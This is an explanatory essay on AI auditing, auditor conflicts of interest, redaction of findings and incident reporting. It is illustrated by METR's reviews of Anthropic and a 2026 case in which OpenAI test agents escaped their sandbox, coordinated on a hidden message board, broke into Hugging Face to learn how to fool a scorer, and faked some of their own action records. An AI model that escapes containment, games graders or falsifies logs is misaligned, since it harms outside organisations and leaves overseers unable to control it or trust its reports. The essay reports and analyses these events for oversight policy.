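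Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's alignment training or safeguards. They described the assessment as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

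It would therefore be accurate but misleading to summarize the review as "METR agrees that the risk is low." The review supports Anthropic's rating but gives little support to its claims about alignment and safeguards. Those claims will matter more as models become more capable.

The withheld examples also show the value of internal documents. The reviewers learned something about Anthropic's monitoring that a reader of the public version couldn't. But all their evidence came from one document that Anthropic wrote. They could find weak arguments and awkward facts in it, but they couldn't check for facts Anthropic had left out. The review tested Anthropic's reasoning more than its models, and it was less than even a level 1 audit, in which auditors run their own tests.

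METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published in November and drew on extensive non-public data. The review covered the risks of AI automating AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews examined different claims, so it isn't possible to say how much the extra access changed METR's judgment.

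More access didn't remove all doubt either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Readers are in an even weaker position, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

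### When a conclusion expires

METR's October conclusion rested mainly on the limited capabilities of particular models, so it can't safely be applied to a more capable successor. An audit can also become out of date after a smaller change, such as the homework company relaxing a filter or letting the chatbot search the web.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system. It should also specify how large a change would require a new review. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the conclusion until someone has checked it. European-style product labels and annual certificates are simpler, but customers can't learn from an unexpired certificate how updates made since it was issued have affected the system.

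Aviation already has a stricter rule, under which an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

Some things need checking more often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would continuously cover the parts that change fastest, such as a product's settings and everyday behaviour.

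METR's reviews already contain simpler versions of these conditions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. Readers can see from this how old the evidence is, but not whether anything important has changed since. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a different approach, in which Anthropic argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. In May 2026, while Anthropic was revising another risk report, METR (2026) committed to publishing a further review if the changes materially affected its opinions.

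For the homework chatbot, an auditor might write:

> On 12 May we concluded, with limited assurance, that version 2.1 gives a dangerous answer in fewer than 1 in 10,000 English conversations about painkiller doses. This conclusion lapses after six months, or sooner if the company changes the underlying model, its instructions to the model or the filter for medical questions, or if it confirms more than 30 dangerous answers in a month.

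The figure of 30 allows for chance. With 200,000 such conversations a month, a chatbot exactly at its limit would give 20 dangerous answers on average, and more than 30 in only about 1% of months. But the company will miss some dangerous answers, so staying below 30 doesn't prove that the chatbot is within its limit.

Deciding which changes should invalidate an audit is harder. If even correcting a spelling mistake in the chatbot's instructions does so, the company will need a new audit almost every week. But if the audit stays valid until there is a new model, the company could remove the medical filter and keep its favourable result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold, for instance for how much more capable a model must become before auditors reassess it.

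The homework company also can't monitor every condition itself, because another developer runs the underlying model. If that developer updates the model without telling its customers, the auditor's conclusion will no longer apply, and neither the company nor the auditor will know.

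## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

Suppose the maker of the homework chatbot asks three firms to bid for the audit of its painkiller claim, and rejects one because it recently refused to confirm another client's figures. Nobody has lied or taken a bribe, but all three firms have learned that being strict can lose them work. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt, for instance by accepting test questions that are a little too easy. The company can also influence the result if its contract lets it edit the report.

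### Paying for your own audit

Some of the best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than a model's alignment.

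AI companies still choose their own evaluators, and sometimes pay them. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damning report could hurt its sales as well as its relationship with Anthropic.

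Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the same announcement. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or government, but neither source exists yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out a test of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass because it is big enough to survive losing one client, but the managers who run the Anthropic account may have more to lose than the firm does.

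Five remedies deal with different parts of this conflict:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Companies pay into a common fund, so no company can withhold an auditor's fee | A company may still choose a lenient auditor |
| Assignment by a third body | A regulator or another outside body picks the auditor | The company may still haggle over the fee; the outside body may be close to the industry |
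| Disclosure of ties | Readers learn about fees, shares and relationships | The ties still exist |
| Cooling-off periods | People must wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits | Fees and friendships; fewer people are available to do the work |
| An overseer of auditors | A separate body inspects auditors and can punish bad work | The company still chooses and pays |

Pooled funding and assignment work best together, as they did in Gujarat, because a developer that still chooses or pays its auditor can use that power to influence the audit. Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the weakest. It also leaves readers to guess how much a consulting contract or a marriage affected a conclusion about cyberattacks.

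The usual model for an overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on each set of accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts and collapsed as a result. But Andersen approved the accounts even though it had a reputation to lose, which is a good argument for having an overseer.

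Congress gave the board the power to register the auditors of listed companies, set standards for them, inspect their work, and fine or bar them. Listed companies fund most of its budget through a compulsory fee, so pooled funding is at least practical. The same law put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and introduced a one-year cooling-off rule, which bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. This system makes leniency riskier but doesn't remove the motive for it, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. An AI version would also need standards to inspect against, which accountancy had long before the 2002 law.

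### Ties that don't involve money

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it runs on donations. In 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. However, AI companies give it free access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

Its main difficulty is social capture, in which evaluators come to see a company's choices as the staff do, because the staff are their friends, former colleagues or possible future ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a METR employee who was one of the lead outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the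 board after the investigation ended. Another METR employee had recently left Anthropic. Some critics also object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. By that standard, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

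The objection about authority is hard to answer because Anthropic lets METR in voluntarily. The charge of capture is harder to assess. METR's staff published harsh criticism of Anthropic's risk assessment in October, which captured evaluators would be unlikely to do. But outsiders can't know what evaluators without ties to Anthropic would have written about the same evidence. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading labs are well suited to testing their models.

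A strict cooling-off period would therefore exclude some of the best evaluators. It makes more sense to start with recusal, so that nobody assesses the work of a partner or recent employer, and to use several evaluators with different conflicts of interest. Accenture has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, while METR takes no money from AI companies but its staff have friends at them. If both reached the same conclusion from evidence they gathered separately, that conclusion would deserve more trust than if only one had reached it.

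### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had meanwhile been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, which is weak evidence, but the companies' replies confirm part of the account.

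*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

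On 15 October, two days after Reuters published its story, Anthropic announced a new arrangement with METR, whose staff can publish their conclusions without a veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. The arrangement is an improvement on METR's lightweight review that month, which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely. Anthropic's right to approve new firms is more worrying, because a new firm that needs the contract is least able to contest deletions. Accenture may well be one of those firms, since it started in September.

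Companies argue that they need some control to protect trade secrets. Embedded evaluators may learn how a company trains its models and how much computing power it uses, and could take that knowledge to a rival. Anthropic adds that some of the information could help malicious actors. These fears are reasonable, particularly for companies that hope to sell shares at valuations of a trillion dollars or more.

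Some proposed precautions could do harm. One is to have company employees watch evaluators at work. An engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator that a safeguard often fails while a colleague is taking notes. Another is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This rule is sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would quickly leave few or no qualified ones available and prevent them from comparing companies.

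### Redacting a secret and redacting a bad result

Suppose an auditor finds that the homework chatbot gives dangerous answers in 1 in 2,000 conversations about painkiller doses, five times the company's limit. The cause is a filter that stops working when a message contains a certain sequence of characters. The company can fairly ask the auditor to leave out the sequence, because pupils could use it to switch the filter off. The report would still state the failure rate and that a filter had failed. If the company removed the failure rate, it would be protecting itself from embarrassment.

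A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. METR's November assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is an example. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions and included a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

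Under these terms, an auditor can publish its conclusion more easily than the argument for it. Anthropic let METR publish its finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full version, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused and conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, that a good reason not to publish something was no reason to withhold it from a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

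Byrne is right about the principle. A trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, but a few people under a duty of confidence can read it without revealing it to them. Those people could then check whether the company had removed only secrets. The company would need to trust them not to leak, which may be easier with a few security-cleared specialists than with a whole committee.

A developer can soften a finding by rewording it as well as by redacting it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from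 the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Publishing the uncertainty in the estimate would hardly have helped a rival. METR could correct the impression because its staff had read both versions and could publish the comparison.

Comments from the company can change a report too. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. They said that, apart from cuts they had marked, they had left out nothing relevant to their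 conclusions. Letting a company correct mistakes before publication is good practice, and journalists often do something similar, but readers can't see a change of emphasis the way they can see a marked cut. Auditors could address this by publishing the company's comments and their own replies, with any secrets removed.

### Too few auditors

Better rules on payment and publication won't help much if there are few competent auditors. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, including people who evaluate models, write technical standards or run training and certification. The interviewees agreed that auditors check companies' claims about performance and risk, and that the job requires technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs.

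Most established professions use certification to show clients who is competent. The interviewees liked the idea but disagreed about who should grant the certificates, and some worried that certificates wouldn't make audits more effective. They also disagreed about technical standards. Standards would make audits more consistent, but some practitioners found that they narrowed what an auditor looked at. Some of the interviewees could earn money from a certification scheme, so their doubts about it are more persuasive than their support.

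Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, since auditing a bank's lending software takes different skills from auditing a social media platform. They also want training and standards to show how assurance serves clients' business priorities, because companies won't otherwise buy it while regulation is weak. That is realistic, but it brings back the original conflict of interest, since an audit firm that sells its work as good for revenue will find it awkward to deliver a report that delays a launch. Groves and colleagues partly answer this by calling for strong professional norms and an ethical culture among auditors.

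There is a serious argument that the field is too immature for compulsory audits, and that if governments required them now, companies might buy certificates that mean very little. Anthropic admits that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, because evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations ignore how often models create software vulnerabilities and how much their answers vary with the prompt. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it benefits if people find existing tests inadequate, but the UK AI Security Institute's work on the wording of questions supports his point about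 prompts.

The industry could write the standards first. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body. This would draw on the people who know the systems best, but it would also let the companies under audit decide what counts as passing. Waiting to make audits compulsory may also keep the field immature, because interviewees in *Going pro?* named regulation as a major reason for auditing to become a profession.

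The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. This supports giving auditors a narrow mandate at first. An auditor can already check whether a company released the version it tested and followed its own approval rule. A law could require those checks now and postpone certificates of alignment until auditors know how to assess it.

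### State laws on who may audit

American states have started to regulate auditors. By late October 2026, California had enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, and Virginia HB 797, according to the Transparency Coalition, whose experts testified at hearings for the California measures. All three laws concern who may audit and under what standards. Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to have annual audits.

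SB 813 asks California's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check whether developers comply with the law and their own safety protocols. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia doesn't yet license AI auditors, but HB 797 directs a state commission on technology and science to study how it could and to recommend legislation, which legislators might consider in early 2027.

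A register gives the state a list of auditors and potentially a way to exclude bad ones. It doesn't by itself change who pays them, and a developer could still pick the most lenient auditor on the list. Registration could also discourage useful outsiders if the state interprets "AI audit" broadly, because an academic who tests chatbots for bias might wonder whether to register first. Under a narrow interpretation, an unregistered firm could call the same service an "evaluation" and keep selling it.

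### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's experience with Local Law 144 shows how much depends on such definitions. The law, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote, but not the developers of generative models. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the year before it is used, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

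In the audit's main calculation, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

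Employers have even more discretion over whether the law applies. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can decide that its tool falls outside the law, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

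Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. They couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, didn't use the kind of tool it covers, or had decided that it didn't cover theirs. Some may have received poor audit results and risked a fine rather than publish them.

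The city's enforcement didn't clear this up. The city department responsible for enforcing the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Audit laws for AI developers can avoid part of this problem if coverage depends on facts that outsiders can check, such as a company's revenue or whether it has released a model. Where a company has to judge for itself whether the law covers it, legislators could require it to file a short explanation if it decides it is exempt. Such filings would at least have given New York's investigators an explanation for each of the 373 websites where they found no audit report.

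## Incident reporting: learning from failures that have happened

Suppose the homework chatbot has passed its audit, and a 15-year-old with a bad cold asks it how many painkillers he can take. The chatbot gives the maximum dose printed on the packet. It doesn't warn him that the cold remedy he has been drinking all day contains the same drug, and he ends up in hospital. The red team had seen answers like this but had marked them correct under its grading rules. The auditor used the same rules, so it missed the problem too.

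Real events can expose mistakes like this because they aren't limited to what the company thought to test. But the company learns from an event only if somebody notices it, reports it and works out why it happened.

### From a complaint to a changed safeguard

The company's automated monitors are unlikely to flag the boy's conversation, because the dose was right. The company finds out when his mother complains through the app. Companies often learn of failures this way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

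An employee on duty then has to decide whether the complaint is genuine, how serious it is and who needs to know that night. They also need to save the conversation, the model version and the company's instructions to the model before a routine update or deletion destroys them. If the case looks serious, the company might temporarily switch off all answers about doses. It should also notify the developer of the underlying model, whose other customers may have the same problem, and any authority the law specifies.

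Investigators then work out what happened and why nobody prevented it. Besides finding that the model left out a warning, they need to know who wrote the grading rule and whether the pharmacist on the red team objected to it. Finally, the company publishes the findings that others can use, without identifying the boy, and changes the safeguard, perhaps by having the chatbot ask what else the user has taken.

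The process can stop at any of these stages. If the employee on duty files the complaint under "user error", for example, no investigation will follow.

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

If the boy's mother had seen his screen and taken the tablets away, the event would have been a near miss. If a school nurse had got the same answer while trying out the chatbot, with no sick pupil involved, she would have found a flaw. The event, the near miss and the flaw all have the same cause, and the company could make the same repair after any of them. It is better to learn from near misses and flaws, since nobody has been hurt.

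The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, counts near misses as incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only events in which harm occurred. They also found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

Reporting systems also differ in whether reporting is mandatory and who can read the reports. Mandatory reports can still be confidential. For example, California's *SB 53* requires developers to report incidents but exempts those reports from public-records requests. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Public reporting lets other developers and customers learn from incidents directly, but companies will usually say less in public than they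 would to a regulator.

### What developers must report, and how fast

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident". An earlier version of the act had a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The EU code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers of general-purpose models a way to meet a reporting duty in the AI Act.

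| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to model weights or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to elicit it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
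| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents linked to the model | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |

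Neither American law would clearly require anyone to report the boy's poisoning. He was injured, but a model that gives incomplete advice about tablets isn't out of its developer's control in any ordinary sense. The EU code covers serious harm to health, so the developer of the underlying model would have to report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. But the code doesn't apply to the homework company, and if that company says nothing, the developer may never have to report.

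Short deadlines get information sooner to people who can limit the damage, but early reports contain more guesswork. The EU code therefore calls for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

### Gaps in definition, monitoring and reporting

Sidhu and colleagues compared the main legal and voluntary schemes and found gaps at each stage. The schemes' definitions differ in how they treat near misses and leave it unclear where one incident ends and another begins. If a chatbot gives the same bad answer to 40 teenagers, one database might record one incident and another 40.

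Monitoring is patchy because the signs of an incident are spread across organizations. The homework company has the conversation, the developer knows about changes to the model, and the hospital has the diagnosis. Sidhu and colleagues also read the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only about half described a dedicated procedure for responding to incidents. OpenAI's framework mentioned a response plan but gave no operational details. More monitoring would only partly help, because staff who receive too many alerts begin to miss important ones, and detailed logs can expose users' private conversations.

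Reporting schemes collect different facts because their designers haven't agreed what the reports are for. A regulator that only wants to know which cases to investigate needs much less detail than a researcher looking for causes. Even an "end date" could mean either the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

The proposed template from Sidhu and colleagues deals with several of these problems. The reporter files an initial version, then adds follow-ups under the same number. Dates and numbers carry the label "known", "estimated" or "unknown", so nobody has to wait for certainty. The form separates what the system did from what may have caused it, and its intended use from its actual use. The homework company's first report might include:

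> **Started:** 9 October (known). **Detected:** 11 October (known). **Ended:** unknown.
> **What the system did:** Version 2.1 gave the maximum dose printed on a painkiller's packet and did not ask about other medicines.
> **Affected:** One user, aged 15, was treated in hospital. Other users: unknown.
> **Suspected factors:** Model; grading rules; no check for other medicines.

The template suits harm better than near misses. It requires the reporter to describe an impact and choose a type of harm, which would be awkward if the mother had taken the tablets away in time. It also requires a first name and surname, which could discourage employees from reporting their employer. A receiving body could fix both problems fairly easily by adding a near-miss option and keeping names separate from the rest of the report.

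### Why news stories can't give incident rates

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from databases. The OECD's monitor scans reputable media, while the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public and has used a leaderboard to encourage them. The number of entries in a database depends on three things:

> entries = uses × failure rate × chance that a failure becomes an entry

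Usually only the company knows the first, and nobody knows the third. Suppose a chatbot gives 2,000 dangerous answers one year, and 1 in 100 reaches a database, producing 20 entries. The next year the company halves the dangerous answers to 1,000, but a lawsuit has made journalists interested in the subject, so 1 in 20 reaches the database, producing 50 entries. Entries would more than double even though the chatbot had become safer.

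Comparisons between products have the same problem, because a famous chatbot with a billion users will have more entries than an obscure one, even if it fails less often per conversation. Journalists also tend to cover sudden, visible harm rather than slight harm to many people. For example, a hiring tool might rank older applicants a little too low, and those applicants may never learn that the tool was involved.

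Incident databases can show that a failure is possible, and red-teamers can take test questions from them. But to estimate how often failures happen, researchers would need companies to count both failures and uses under a common definition.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, but the agents were supposed to stay in isolated computing environments without access to the public internet. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together show that OpenAI had received several warnings that the agents weren't staying there.

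| Date | What happened | Who knew, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training used an internal software service to leave one another messages and reach the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and the agents' message board, but advised that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought the service down | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, and repaired it; leaders of incident response weren't aware of the message board |
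| 8–13 July | After testing resumed, agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It told the public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised that they were investigating the same incident |
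| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public learned whose agents they were |

The failure in June and early July was mainly in triage. The alerts worked, and staff found the message board, but this information didn't reach the leaders who needed it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period outside investigators studied, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

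During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. Its staff instead ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers. Investigators may therefore need permission to bypass safeguards that are sensible for ordinary users.

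### Six days at OpenAI

Fortune reported within days that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report and invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and findings.

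OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI added the last question and limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the agents' first messages in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

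The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages, and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had cut off access to the model after the incident. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, though they could ask for more data. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

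OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but a body that didn't need a company's invitation could have written more freely.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its work and warned that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. At least some of the evidence was also unreliable, since agents had faked small parts of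 about 7% of the records. Future investigators should, where they can, check the analysis with another developer's model.

The outside investigation still improved the account of what had happened. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal the test answers. METR's investigators concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would therefore have done little to address this motive. Removing impossible tasks might have done more, because most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks with no legitimate solution.

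However, nobody outside OpenAI investigated why it had let the tests continue after the June alert. The seven questions were about the agents, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hadn't published the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. METR's investigators described the main restriction in those instructions, but readers can't judge the wording for themselves.

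### Why California's law didn't require a report

OpenAI gave KQED no information for *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. California's SB 53 did not require it to do so. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

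The absence of death or injury is the clearer part of that explanation. The exception for evaluations is in the clause about models that deceive their developer, and it covers only tests meant to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so one could argue that the exception did not cover agents that hid messages and studied how to alter records of their own actions. But the clause would still apply only if their behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first.

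A better threshold would include unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. The EU code already lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them, but it is less clear how far its duties cover a research model that a company never meant to release. According to the commentator Goryachev, OpenAI later cited this incident when it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

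### Companies' reasons for silence

A company that publishes an honest account of a failure may give evidence to people who want to sue it, and may lose customers to a competitor that kept quiet about similar failures. Charnock and colleagues mention legal and reputational risk as reasons developers may resist outside assessors. These fears are realistic, and strongest when a company's own mistakes contributed to the harm.

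The fear that attackers will learn from a report is a better reason to delay publication than to avoid it. OpenAI privately told the maker of the vulnerable software about the weaknesses so the maker could fix them. Hugging Face later published a technical account with specific lines of code. Companies can also leave out a working attack method and still say when they were warned, who decided to continue and what harm followed.

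Silence about incidents also harms other developers. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). KQED points out that other companies may have had similar incidents even though they haven't announced any. They may not have looked for them, or may not have disclosed what they found.

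Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system is run by NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that can punish the people who report. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally doesn't use the reports against the people who filed them, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

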